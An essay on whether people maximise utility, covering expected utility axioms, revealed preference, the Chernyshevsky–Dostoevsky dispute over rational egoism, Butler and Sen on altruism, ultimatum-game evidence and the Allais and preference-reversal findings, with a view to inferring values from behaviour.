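# Are humans utility maximisers? The critique of rational self-interest and what it means for learning values from behaviour

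## What it means to say that people maximise utility

A utility maximiser is an agent that always chooses the available option with the highest score on a single numerical scale. Economists call this scale a utility function, and they built much of their theory of consumers and markets on the premise that people behave this way. Philosophers use the same premise in accounts of rational decision. So do computer scientists who want machines to learn what people value, since many of their methods treat a person's behaviour as a more or less reliable attempt to score highly on such a scale. Urbina and Ruiz-Villaverde (2019) recount in *A Critical Review of Homo Economicus from Five Approaches* that the economist Thorstein Veblen was mocking the premise as early as 1898. He complained that his colleagues took a human being for a calculator of pleasures and pains, and this complaint is still common.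 But "people maximise utility" has several meanings, and an objection that refutes one may not apply to another.

Suppose a woman buys a year's gym membership in January, goes twice, and spends her other evenings on the sofa. Did she maximise her utility? An economist may say yes and mean only that each evening she did what she then preferred. The economist may also mean that the whole arrangement was good for her, perhaps because having the option to go was worth the fee even though she hardly used it. Her friends will probably say no, because she wanted to be fit, knew that exercise would help, had already paid, and still stayed at home. Economists have studied the attendance records of real gym members, but such records can't settle the disagreement until both sides agree on what "maximise utility" means.

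### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

In economics, a preference is a comparison of two options that takes account of everything that matters to the person, so the options must be described fully. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the basic models of choice, gives the example of coffee and beer. Hardly anyone prefers one to the other in the abstract, but a person may well prefer coffee at seven in the morning and beer on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn.

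Economists usually require two things of such preferences. Completeness means that she can compare any two options, either preferring one or being indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C. When the list of options is finite, these two axioms are enough to guarantee a utility function. In the chapter's illustration, she writes her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and ties on the same row. Completeness gives every option a row, and transitivity ensures that no option needs more than one. Any numbering that gives higher rows higher numbers is a utility function, so for three rows the numbers 3, 2, 1 work as well as 900, 7, −4. A utility in this sense marks an option's place in a ranking, not an amount of pleasure. If a banana has a higher utility than an apple,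 that records her preference for the banana but doesn't explain it.

Economists took a long time to arrive at this minimal notion of utility. For Jeremy Bentham, in the eighteenth century, utility was a measure of pleasure and pain. According to *Rationality* (Blume and Easley, 2007), economists did not generally recognise until the 1930s that a theory of demand needs only the order in which a person ranks the options. *Expected utility* (Quiggin, 2002) describes how numerical utility then returned almost immediately, because the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern needed it to analyse choices between gambles.

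They applied completeness and transitivity to gambles as well as to sure things, and added two axioms, continuity and independence. Under continuity, if she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is as good to her as B. Independence, which has been far more disputed, requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise to the same gamble with B in place of A, whatever C is. For example, if she prefers swimming to running, she should also prefer a coin toss between swimming and going to the dentist to one between running and going to the dentist, since the dentist is equally likely in both.

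Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy these four axioms prefers one gamble to another exactly when it has the higher expected utility, that is, the average of the utilities of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

These numbers contain more information than a ranking. Suppose someone prefers a swim to a run and a run to the sofa, and we assign the swim a utility of 1 and the sofa 0. If she is indifferent between a certain run and a gamble with a 70% chance of the swim and a 30% chance of the sofa, the run must have a utility of 0.7, the gamble's expected utility. Only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary.

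The theorem assumes that a person's preferences obey the axioms, but experimenters have found many that do not. Nor does it show that anyone calculates expected utilities in her head. The numbers summarise what she prefers, whatever her reasons, and do not measure her welfare (how well her life goes for her).

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences, but an observer has to find out what those are. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed looking only at choices. A revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to someone solely from what she chose and what else she could have chosen. Samuelson wanted a theory of the consumer "freed from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted by Blume and Easley), and he replaced introspection with a test of consistency. A consumer who chooses A when B is available must never choose B when A is available.

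Imagine that an observer offers the gym member her evenings in pairs. From gym and pool she takes the gym, from pool and sofa the pool, and from gym and sofa the gym. Scores of 3 for the gym, 2 for the pool and 1 for the sofa reproduce every choice. Now change a single answer, so that from gym and sofa she takes the sofa. A utility function would have to satisfy

u(gym) > u(pool) > u(sofa) > u(gym)

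which would make u(gym) larger than itself. No function can do that. And if the observer then offers all three at once, she is bound to fail Samuelson's test, because whichever option she takes, there is another on the table that she chose over it when the two stood alone.

Even choices that pass the test are less informative than they look, because they also depend on what a person believes her options are. As *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* points out, she can prefer x to y and still take y because she wrongly thinks x is unavailable. A gym member who wrongly believes the gym closes at six will stay home at seven even if she would rather go, and an observer who knows the real opening hours will conclude that she prefers to stay home.

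### Four claims and two conclusions

Most people who call human beings utility maximisers have more in mind than a set of choices free of cycles. The economist Woodford describes what standard welfare analysis takes for granted: that people have stable and well-defined preferences, are fully aware of them, and reliably choose what ranks highest. Urbina and Ruiz-Villaverde count five assumptions in *homo economicus*, the economist's model human being, and they list self-interest separately from the requirement that preferences be complete and transitive. For the questions at issue here, how much behaviour tells an observer about values and how much good advice can do, four claims carry the weight:

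1. People have consistent preferences.
2. Those preferences aim at their own good.
3. People know what serves that good.
4. They act on what they know.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. A nurse who volunteers for every Christmas shift so that colleagues with small children can be at home may rank her shifts perfectly consistently, but she is not ranking them by self-interest, if self-interest means her own good as distinct from whatever she happens to want. A man who cares about his own health above everything else may spend his money on a supplement that does nothing for it. His preferences aim at his own good, but he is wrong about what serves it. According to her friends, the gym member wants her own good and knows what would serve it, but she stays on the sofa.

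Her case also shows why the definition of preference matters. If a preference is whatever choice reveals, then she preferred the sofa, and nobody can fail to act on a preference. The claim that people act on what they know can be false only if there is some fact about what she wants, or what is good for her, apart from what she does. The economist Amartya Sen made a related complaint in 1977, in a passage that Hodgson (2012) quotes in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*. Sen complained that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, sum up her idea of what should be done and describe her actual choices.

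People usually draw two conclusions from the four claims together. One is that an observer can learn what people value from their behaviour, such as what they buy, where they work and how they spend their evenings. The other is that people who don't know what is in their interest will pursue it once someone tells them what it is. A good deal of public information and political persuasion is based on that hope.

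The two conclusions depend on the claims in different ways. An observer who infers values from behaviour needs people to have a consistent ranking, and he needs ignorance and weakness of will to be rare, because otherwise he will record their mistakes as preferences. If by "values" he means what is good for people, he also needs the claim about self-interest. The adviser accepts that people do not know what is good for them, since otherwise she would have nothing to tell them. She can supply that knowledge, but she has to assume that they want their own good and will act on it once they know what it is.

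### Utility as a description of choice

Economists have a well-known reply to the objection that real people are not like this. Friedman (1953) argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that a theory should be tested only by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. One of his examples was the hypothesis that leaves on a tree are positioned as if each were deliberately seeking as much sunlight as its neighbours allowed. Leaves don't seek anything, but the hypothesis correctly implies that they will generally be denser on the south side of the tree, and less so where something shades that side. Similarly, an expert billiard player makes his shots as if he knew the mathematics of the table, and Friedman thought that firms behave, under a wide range of circumstances, as if they were calculating how to maximise their expected returns.

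This is a strong defence against the complaint that people do no sums before they shop, but a weaker reason to assume that people maximise utility in general. Friedman wanted predictions that could turn out false, and he insisted that economic theory be "more than a structure of tautologies". He was also confident in the billiards hypothesis because a player who could not somehow reach much the same result as the mathematics would not be an expert. Gym members are not selected in this way, because people who waste their membership fees go on being consumers.

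*The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) defends a more radical position, that economics should not concern itself with what happens in the chooser's head. According to the 2008 version, as quoted in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?* (Schipper, 2009), the standard approach treats "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonymous, and welfare and choice as synonymous too. On this view, psychology or brain science may inspire a new theory, but they add nothing if the theory implies nothing new about choices. On this thin reading of utility, the gym member maximised hers by definition, both when she paid in January and on every evening when she did not go.

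Hodgson objects that a theory which fits every possible behaviour explains none of it. He separates two claims that people often confuse when they use the word "rational". One is that people maximise an explicit payoff, such as the money at stake in an experiment, and experiments have refuted this. The other is that people maximise utility, which nobody can observe, so no experiment could count against it. For example, when offered $10 for certain or a 2% chance of $1,000, which is worth $20 on average, some people take the $10. They are not maximising expected money, but if we assume they dislike risk, we can still describe them as maximising expected utility. That assumption is fair, because the theory was always meant to allow for such tastes. An earlier version of the paper, Hodgson (2003), gives an example that is more awkward for the theory. Some early models of voting implied that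 nobody would vote, since the trouble of voting outweighs the benefit that a single voter can expect from it. Those models failed because people vote in large numbers, but theorists kept the claim that voters maximise utility by assuming that people get utility from the act of voting.

No utility function fits the cycle among gym, pool and sofa if these are treated as three options. But a defender of the hypothesis can count the sofa that lost to the pool and the sofa that beat the gym as different options, because they belonged to different evenings, with different weather and a different day's work behind them. The cycle then disappears. Three answers are enough to refute the hypothesis if the observer fixes the list of options beforehand, but no answers can refute it if the theorist may split options afterwards. Computer scientists have proved a general result of this kind for the reward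 functions used in machine learning. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* reports a limit proposed by the philosopher John Broome, under which two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This would block arbitrary redescriptions, but it would also require a judgement about which preferences are rational, which a record of choices can't supply.

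Hodgson argues that utility maximisation is not a tautology, because it could be false that people maximise anything, but that no observation could show it to be false. He doesn't think this makes the premise worthless, since every science relies on a few untestable premises, such as the principle that every event has a cause. He objects that when a utility model does predict something, the prediction comes entirely from extra assumptions about what people want. Saying only that someone acted to maximise their utility therefore doesn't explain why they acted as they did.

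Critics who accept Hodgson's argument can no longer say that experiments have refuted utility maximisation as such. Experiments can refute only narrower claims, for instance that people maximise money, or that their choices among options fixed in advance are transitive. I think defenders of the thin reading also give up more than they usually admit.

Their theory is safe from evidence because it makes claims only about choice, and so none about welfare. Gul and Pesendorfer use "welfare" as another word for choice, but then the statement that the gym member was better off at home means only that she stayed there. Schipper gives the example of a black box that selects x from a set containing x and y. On choice evidence alone, the box has maximised its welfare. Most economists would withdraw that verdict on learning that the box holds a machine, but they would then be relying on evidence other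 than choice. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) go further in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, arguing that choices alone can never reveal which situations make people better off, even with unlimited data and perfectly rational choosers. An economist who wants to say that the evenings at home were good for her, or that a leaflet about heart disease would get her off the sofa, needs the claims about her good, her knowledge and her conduct, and evidence can count against all of those.

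## Whether people pursue their own interest

The claim that people's preferences aim at their own good is much older than utility theory and doesn't depend on its mathematics. Its strongest form is psychological egoism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines as the view that each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare. This view allows for kindness as a means to that aim. A man might drive his neighbour to hospital, for example, but ultimately for his own sake, perhaps to earn thanks or to avoid feeling guilty. The encyclopedia distinguishes psychological egoism from the normative view that a person ought to do whatever maximises her self-interest. Someone could hold either view without the other. For instance, she might accept the normative view but think that most people are more generous than they ought to be.

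In Russia in the 1860s, a group of radicals drew up plans for a new society based on a doctrine historians call rational egoism. It combined the claim that people act out of self-interest with the hope that they will pursue their interest once someone shows them what it is, so the dispute over the doctrine bears on both.

### Chernyshevsky's case

The best-known statement of the doctrine is Nikolai Chernyshevsky's novel *What Is to Be Done?* (1863), which he wrote in a St Petersburg fortress while awaiting trial for subversion. Its young heroine, Vera Pavlovna, escapes the marriage her mother has planned for her, sets up a dressmaking co-operative, and dreams of a future society that lives in a crystal palace like the glass and iron hall of London's Great Exhibition. Farrell (2023), in *Fyodor Dostoevsky and the Ungrateful Biped*, describes how seriously readers took the novel. They founded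 sewing workshops and communes modelled on those in the book, and Lenin borrowed its title for his own book.

Chernyshevsky puts the theory into a conversation between Vera and Lopukhov, a medical student who tutors her brother. Vera asks whether people are governed only by the calculation of their own advantage, and Lopukhov says they are. He says he studied because his family needed a wage earner and chose medicine because doctors live better than minor officials. His love of science was a bonus. Vera then asks whether she should accept a rich suitor she dislikes. He tells her to consider everything and choose what is most advantageous, and adds that nobody could blame her for the result, since her personality and circumstances would have made it necessary.

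She then suggests that caprice decides whether she turns the pages of her music with her right hand or her left. Lopukhov denies it. He says that if she doesn't think about it, she uses the more convenient hand, and if she decides to use the right one, that idea also had causes. The example shows that the theory is meant to cover even trivial choices. Dostoevsky would later defend caprice against this kind of explanation.

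Chernyshevsky thinks that people who seek their own advantage still harm one another partly out of ignorance. In Lopukhov's view, people become smarter rather quickly once they realise that it is to their advantage. But Chernyshevsky also blames circumstances. In a mock eulogy of Vera's grasping mother, Marya Aleksevna, he tells her that she does bad things because her surroundings demand it, and that in different surroundings she would gladly become harmless or even useful. So he did not expect lectures to be enough. Michael Katz and William Wagner, in their introduction to the English translation, explain that he wanted institutions under which whatever pleased a person would also benefit society. He thought enlightened people would work for such institutions because their own welfare depends on the general level of prosperity.

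The argument therefore has three steps. People always do what they believe is most to their advantage. Under the right institutions, each person's true advantage matches everyone else's. So people who live under those institutions and know their true advantage will do what is good for all.

The second step is weaker than it looks, even if we grant the first. My welfare may depend on general prosperity, but my own actions hardly affect it. In a workshop of fifty seamstresses who share their takings equally, a woman who slips away for the afternoon bears only a fiftieth of the loss and has the whole afternoon to herself. Chernyshevsky's heroine seems to have noticed the difficulty, because she insists that her first recruits be honest and good. The co-operative therefore starts with people who already have the motives it was meant to produce.

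The first step has a different problem, which is that the meaning of "advantage" can be stretched. Lopukhov refuses payment and honours for the work he does for others because the pleasure of doing it is enough reward. Chernyshevsky even remarks that Lopukhov's idea of advantage is not quite the same as Marya Aleksevna's. If the pleasure of helping strangers counts as an advantage, the theory fits saints as well as misers and no longer predicts which a person will be.

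### The reply from underground

Fyodor Dostoevsky published *Notes from Underground* in 1864. As a young man he had belonged to a circle of socialists and spent four years in a Siberian prison camp for it. The book's unnamed narrator is a forty-year-old retired official, spiteful and friendless, who addresses his confession to imaginary "gentlemen" who hold Chernyshevsky's opinions. He argues against them in chapters 7 to 9 of Part One, between jokes and insults, but the premises of his argument can be set out in order.

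The narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* disputes the idea that people do nasty things only because they don't know their true interests. He asks when, in thousands of years, anyone has acted from interest alone. Millions of people, he says, have understood their interests perfectly well and still taken a more dangerous path, though nobody forced them to. His examples are the wars of Napoleon, the American Civil War, and a friend who explains clearly what reason requires and does the opposite within a quarter of an hour.

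These examples are not equally good. People who start wars often expect to gain by them, and may be wrong. The friend could be suffering from ordinary weakness of will, which doesn't change a person's aims. The narrator's examples count against the first step of the rational egoists' argument only if the people in them see their own advantage and deliberately reject it.

His second premise gives a reason why somebody might. He says the reformers took their list of human advantages from statistics and economics: prosperity, wealth, freedom, peace. They left out "the most advantageous advantage", in the translation quoted in *Russian thought lecture 5* (Young, 2012), which is a person's own free wanting, however wild or stupid. He means that what a person wants should come from her and not from a correct calculation of what she ought to want. This must differ from political liberty or a wide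 choice of goods, since freedom is already on the reformers' list. He values it above the other advantages because it preserves what he thinks most precious, personality and individuality. A person may knowingly want something harmful simply to have the right to want it.

From these premises he predicts what would happen in the crystal palace. If scientists discovered the laws of human action and printed them in a table, like a table of logarithms, every question about what to do would already have an answer. A person would then be no more than a piano key, which sounds when somebody presses it. Someone with nothing to do but sleep, eat cakes and keep the species going would risk even the cakes to do something of his own. Sooner or later a sneering gentleman would propose overthrowing the whole system, and he would find followers.

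In Chapter 9, the narrator raises a different doubt. People may care more about pursuing a goal than reaching it, like chess players who care more for the game than for its end, or engineers who love building roads and don't much mind where they go. If so, a society in which everyone had got what they wanted would satisfy nobody. This is a good point against some utopias, but it has less to do with freedom than the narrator thinks, because a planner could meet it by leaving people plenty of goals to work towards.

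The narrator insists only that there is one case in which people may defy their own interest, which is enough to refute a theory that they never do. His prediction of revolt needs more support, since the palace could survive a few people acting this way. Dostoevsky had some evidence for this prediction. In prison, as Young points out, he had watched convicts do things that were bound to bring punishment in order to show that they still had a will.

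### Whose argument is it?

Readers have disagreed for more than a century about whether this is Dostoevsky's own view. Scanlan's *The Case against Rational Egoism in Dostoevsky’s Notes from Underground* sets out the best-known argument that it isn't, which comes from Dostoevsky's biographer Joseph Frank. Frank reads the book as satire. The narrator has accepted the premises of Chernyshevsky and the other radicals, including their denial of free will, but his conscience revolts at what follows, because in a world without free will nobody is responsible for anything. On this reading, his outbursts show what happens to a person who takes rational egoism seriously, and should not be read as a philosophical argument.

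Scanlan thinks there is one. According to The Atlas Society's *Dostoevsky, Nietzsche, and Ayn Rand's Moral Triad* (1999), which quotes him at length, he reads the narrator as a portrait of a real egoist, meant to expose "Chernyshevsky's sham egoists with their contrived goodness". In Scanlan's account, the narrator denies both that the radicals know what people's true interests are and that those interests are in harmony. Scanlan also argues that Dostoevsky shared the narrator's belief in the strength of the drive for free expression, and cites Dostoevsky's description of a convict's sudden violence as a "desire to assert himself". Farrell also reads the narrator's arguments as Dostoevsky's own.

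The two readings are closer than they seem if we separate describing people from advising them. Dostoevsky could agree with his narrator that people will damage themselves to prove that they are free, and still think it a miserable way to live. He complained to his brother that the censors had cut a passage in which he deduced from all this "the need for faith and Christ". In a slightly earlier account of his travels in Europe, he described his own ideal as a conscious and entirely voluntary sacrifice of oneself for everyone.

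The book's second part also gives readers reason to be cautious about the narrator's testimony. He forces himself on a dinner with old schoolfellows who dislike him, then paces in front of them for three hours to show that he doesn't need their company. Later he drives away Liza, a prostitute who has offered him affection. Young argues that by this time he cannot act otherwise, so his self-destructive behaviour shows his lack of freedom. She also questions how much such an isolated man can know about human nature. Both points are fair. Someone who always does the opposite of what is good for him is as predictable as someone who always does what is good for him, so the gentlemen could tabulate his actions too.

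### Freedom as one more good

An economist who reads these chapters today will probably reply that if people care about choosing for themselves, we can include that in the utility function. The narrator's gentlemen make the same reply when they tell him that his mysterious advantage is still an advantage.

In symbols, let v(x) be the value of an outcome x to a person, let c be 1 if she chose the outcome and 0 if somebody chose it for her, and let k be the worth to her of having chosen. Then

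u(x, c) = v(x) + k·c

Suppose a woman scores each flat by its value and adds 5 if she chooses it herself. A housing office assigns her a flat with a value of 10, and she could find a worse one with a value of 7. The assigned flat scores 10 and her own choice scores 12, so she maximises her utility by turning down the better flat. Her choice violates neither completeness nor transitivity.

Hannon's *An Analysis of Freedom and Rational Egoism in Notes From Underground* quotes Scanlan's claim that freedom, as Dostoevsky understands it, "cannot be assigned a relative weight in a system of ranked advantages", because people will pursue it whatever they must give up. If he is right, this is a problem for expected utility theory. Someone for whom freedom outranks everything else would prefer being free and rich to being free and poor, and being free and poor to being unfree and rich. The theory's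 continuity axiom then requires some gamble between the best and worst of these lives that she finds exactly as good as the middle one. No such gamble exists, because she would rather be free and poor for certain than accept any chance, however small, of the unfree life. So no expected utility function can represent her preferences, even though she ranks the three lives clearly.

Most people seem willing to give up some control for enough money. They take jobs under managers for a better salary and let a fund decide how to invest their pensions. Such a person has a finite k, and the formula fits her.

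Dostoevsky has a better answer than giving free wanting infinite weight. Once the gentlemen add free wanting to their table, they can also use it to predict the narrator's defiance, including when a man will put out his tongue at the crystal palace. The narrator anticipates this. He replies that if even chaos and curses can be calculated in advance, a man will go mad on purpose to be rid of reason and have his way.

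The first half of this answer is correct, but it applies only to published predictions. Suppose a man wants above all to prove a prediction wrong, and a planner must announce whether he will take tea or coffee. He takes whichever drink she doesn't announce, so no announcement can be right, however much she knows. But her private forecast can be right every time, because she can announce one drink and write down the other. The man consistently prefers defying the announcement to complying with it, and a utility function can represent that preference.

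The narrator can't escape the table by going mad. If he goes mad for a purpose, that purpose is one more thing he wants, and the table can include it. If he has lost the power to act for purposes at all, he has no more free choice than a piano key. Hannon notices that the dispute also depends on what each side means by freedom. The narrator means the ability to do otherwise, whatever reason recommends, while Chernyshevsky could say that a person is free when she acts on her own reason, and such a person would feel no urge to escape a correct table.

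The reply from underground considerably weakens Chernyshevsky's position, though it does not refute the thesis that people maximise some utility function. His reformers hoped to work out what is good for people and arrange it for them, but if k is greater than zero, arranging it destroys part of the good. They cannot repair the loss by arranging more. Telling people more about their interests would not help either, since the person who refuses the assigned flat is not mistaken about the flats.

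Theorists saved their account of voting by adding a taste for voting. Economists could use k in the same way, invoking it whenever somebody turns down a good offer. Including k is justified only if someone can measure it separately from the refusals it is supposed to explain.

### What people will pay to decide

*The Lure of Authority* (2013), by the economists Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening, describes a laboratory experiment on whether people want to make decisions themselves. One player, the principal, could choose between projects that paid different amounts, or give the authority to choose to another player, the agent. The economist Bart Wilson reports in an essay for Econlib that in well over half of many such decisions, principals kept the authority even though they would have earned more by giving it up.

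Fehr and his colleagues attributed much of this to a "disutility for being overruled", which they explained with a model of regret. A principal who hands over authority may see the agent pick a project other than the one she wanted, and regret letting him. If she expects this, she keeps the authority to avoid the regret. The narrator of *Notes from Underground* has a different motive, because he wants to exercise his will, while the principal may only want to avoid feeling foolish.

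Björn Bartling, Fehr and Herz designed a cleaner measurement in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). A principal again chose whether to keep a decision or delegate it, but she also stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent before delegating. More effort raised the chance of success, so at that minimum she was indifferent between keeping the decision, with one set of chances, and delegating it, with another. Later in the session she valued the same two sets of chances as plain lotteries, with no decision to keep or delegate. If she had cared only about the money, she would have valued the two lotteries equally. If she instead valued the "keep" lottery at 100 points and the "delegate" lottery at 110, she had required a premium of 10 points to give up the decision. The large majority of subjects valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them.

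Each subject prices both lotteries herself, so her attitude to risk cannot easily explain the gap between the prices. Regret at being overruled is harder to exclude. A subject can be overruled only when someone else holds the right to decide, so if she dreads this, she would ask more to hand the right over. The difference in prices doesn't separate that dread from a love of choosing. The distinction hardly matters for the formula, since k can stand for either. It matters more to someone who wants to know what people value, because a guarantee that the subject could reverse the agent's choice might remove her regret without satisfying her wish to choose.

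Wilson objects to inferring such motives from choices at all. When a shopper buys two oranges and an apple instead of four oranges, no economist explains it by her "noncitrus-y disutility from being without an apple". He argues that a disutility from being overruled sounds more respectable only because we all know from ordinary life that people like to be in control. The experimenters brought that meaning with them, and they have nothing apart from the subjects' choices to check it against. This is a strong objection to inferring a motive from a single refusal to delegate. It is weaker against the later design, which priced the lotteries separately to measure what the money alone was worth to each subject. The results show that something other than the money mattered to subjects, though calling it the "value of deciding" is still an interpretation.

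Either way, the subjects named a price. To that extent the experiments support the economist's view over the one Scanlan attributes to Dostoevsky, at least for modest sums and temporary powers in a laboratory. None of the subjects stood to lose their free will entirely, which is what Dostoevsky meant by becoming a piano key.

### Wanting things for other people

The underground man disputes what his advantage is, but the alternative he proposes is still something for himself. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and later a bishop, made the older case against psychological egoism in sermons he published in 1726. His argument starts from people's desires for things other than their own interest.

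Butler distinguished self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from particular desires such as hunger, the wish for revenge, or the wish that a friend should recover. A particular desire is for something outside the person, as hunger is for food. Butler thought that happiness consists largely in getting such things. So self-love cannot be the only desire anyone has, since a person who wanted nothing but her own happiness would have nothing to be happy about. Lopukhov, who takes his reward in the pleasure of working for others, would get no pleasure from the work if he didn't already care whether it got done. An egoist who cites the pleasure as proof of selfishness confuses a result of the desire with its aim.

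Admirers of Butler's argument sometimes overstate it. It shows that people must want something besides their own happiness, but this could be food rather than the good of others. An egoist can also reply that a hungry man really wants to be rid of an unpleasant feeling. But Butler's argument does refute the quickest argument for egoism, that because people find satisfaction in helping others, they help for the sake of that satisfaction. Butler also came close to Dostoevsky in thinking that people had too little regard for their own interest and readily sacrificed it to a passion, for instance by ruining themselves for revenge.

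In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen criticised economists for using a single preference ordering for too many purposes. He distinguished two ways of caring about others, which he called sympathy and commitment. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you feel sick, you have sympathy, and your own welfare depends on theirs. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have commitment.

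The nurse who volunteers for every Christmas shift might be acting from sympathy or from commitment. She acts from sympathy if the thought of her colleagues' children without their mothers would ruin her day off, in which case working may well be better for her. She acts from commitment if she would have enjoyed the day without thinking of them, but believes that people without children ought to take their turn. One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine offering her a pill that would stop her minding about the children. The pill would remove her reason to work if she acts purely from sympathy, but not if she acts from commitment, because then her reason doesn't depend on how she would feel.

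An egoist can account for sympathy, since the sympathetic nurse does what makes her own life go better, though Butler would point out that she must already care about the children for this to be so. Commitment breaks the connection between choice and welfare, because the committed nurse knowingly picks the option that is worse for her. An observer who assumes that she chooses what is good for her will wrongly conclude that she loves working at Christmas. More data about her shifts will not correct this mistake, because the two nurses' shift records look the same.

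### Ultimatum games and the reply to them

Experimenters have tested for selfishness more directly with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, receives a sum of money and offers part of it to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, each keeps their share, and if she refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who cared only about money and knew this would offer the smallest amount possible. Among students in rich countries, however, proposers commonly offer close to half, and responders often turn down low offers.

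The refusals are better evidence against pure self-interest than the offers. A selfish proposer may offer half because he fears a refusal, but a responder who refuses two dollars out of ten gives up the money even though she will not play with him again.

Students might be unusual, so the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his co-authors ran the game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. People did not behave as the selfish model predicts in any of them, and the societies differed from one another much more than groups of students do. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, proposers made low offers and responders almost never refused them, which is about as close as any group came to the selfish model's prediction. The whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia offered more than half on average. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people refused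 offers of more than half. The researchers linked these refusals to local custom, under which accepting a large gift creates an obligation. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and co-operated more in making a living.

Hodgson's distinction between money and utility supplies the usual reply, that such results refute selfishness and leave maximisation alone. Suppose that a responder dislikes getting less than the other player, and that her utility is

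u = own money − α × (other's money − own money)

whenever the other player has more. The number α measures how much she minds. Take a sum of ten dollars and α = 0.5. An offer of two leaves her six dollars behind, so accepting it is worth 2 − 3 = −1, while refusing gives both players nothing and is worth 0. She refuses. An offer of three leaves her four behind and is worth 3 − 2 = 1, so she accepts. She maximises a perfectly ordinary utility function that happens to include somebody else's income.

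One function may not be enough. α would have to be close to zero for a Machiguenga responder, and no positive α explains why a man refuses more than half, since he isn't behind. α also varies within a single culture. Econlib cites one experiment in which 67% of people preferred $25 for themselves and $15 for another person to $40 for themselves and nothing for the other, and a second in which 97% kept the whole $40. The experiments differed in what had happened before the final decision. A theorist can allow for this by letting α depend on where the money came from, who the other player is and what he did earlier. Each addition makes the function fit better but makes it less useful for predicting what the same person would do in a new situation.

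## Whether choices fit any utility function

A responder who turns down an unfair offer may still have orderly preferences, since a utility function can include a dislike of unfairness as easily as greed. Choices between gambles are harder to fit to a utility function. The options consist only of sums of money and the chances of getting them, yet a person's choices often conflict with each other, whatever that person cares about. Some of these conflicts refute only expected utility theory, but others leave no stable ranking for any utility function to represent.

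### The pull of certainty

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example in the early 1950s. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used a version with smaller sums in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They asked 72 people in Israel to choose between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. A typical family's monthly income was a little more than 2,400 pounds. The certain 2,400 was chosen by 82%. When the choice was between a 33% chance of 2,500 and a 34% chance of 2,400, with nothing otherwise, 83% chose the gamble for 2,500.

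Each of these majorities seems reasonable, but nobody who maximises expected utility can belong to both. Set the utility of nothing at zero. Preferring the certain 2,400 means that u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400). Subtract 0.66u(2,400) from both sides, and write the other majority's preference underneath:

0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500)

0.33u(2,500) > 0.34u(2,400)

No utilities satisfy both lines, so no degree of caution or greed about money can explain the pair of choices. The statistician Leonard Savage showed where the conflict comes from by rewriting such gambles as lotteries with a hundred numbered tickets.

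| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 for certain | 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| The gamble offered against it | 0 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| 34% chance of 2,400 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 33% chance of 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |

Within each pair, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes, so under the independence axiom she should ignore them. The two pairs are identical on the first 34 tickets, so she should choose the same way in both. Savage made choices that violate the axiom when Allais put the problem to him, and after looking at the tickets he decided that he had made a mistake. Allais disagreed, because he thought a reasonable person can value security for its own sake when it is available. Someone who refuses a certain 2,400 and then draws ticket 1 has given up money she was sure to get, whereas in the other pair she would probably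 have won nothing anyway.

An economist could reconcile the Allais choices with expected utility by counting "nothing, after refusing a certainty" as a worse outcome than plain "nothing". Splitting options this way makes the utility hypothesis impossible to refute, though it is easier to justify here than usual because people do feel regret. Even without this move, the choices are consistent with the older, weaker idea that people rank their options. They involve four different gambles, and a person can rank the certain 2,400 above its alternative, and the 33% chance above the 34% chance, without the ranking becoming circular.

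### Rankings that depend on the question

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a conflict that does threaten the ranking. One of their bets offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. People often chose the safer bet from pairs like this, but set a higher price on the riskier one when asked for the lowest amount they would sell each bet for. Of 173 subjects, 127 priced the riskier bet higher in every pair in which they had chosen the safer one.

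Suppose a subject prefers the safer bet to the long shot, but would sell the safer bet for $4 and the long shot for $5. If these prices are the sums she finds exactly as good as the bets, her preferences form a cycle, because she prefers the safer bet to the long shot, finds the long shot as good as $5, prefers $5 to $4, and finds $4 as good as the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and then adjusting too little for the odds. On this explanation, the reversals come less from circular preferences than from two methods of answering that rank the same bets differently. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding, paid their subjects real money, and found the reversals again.

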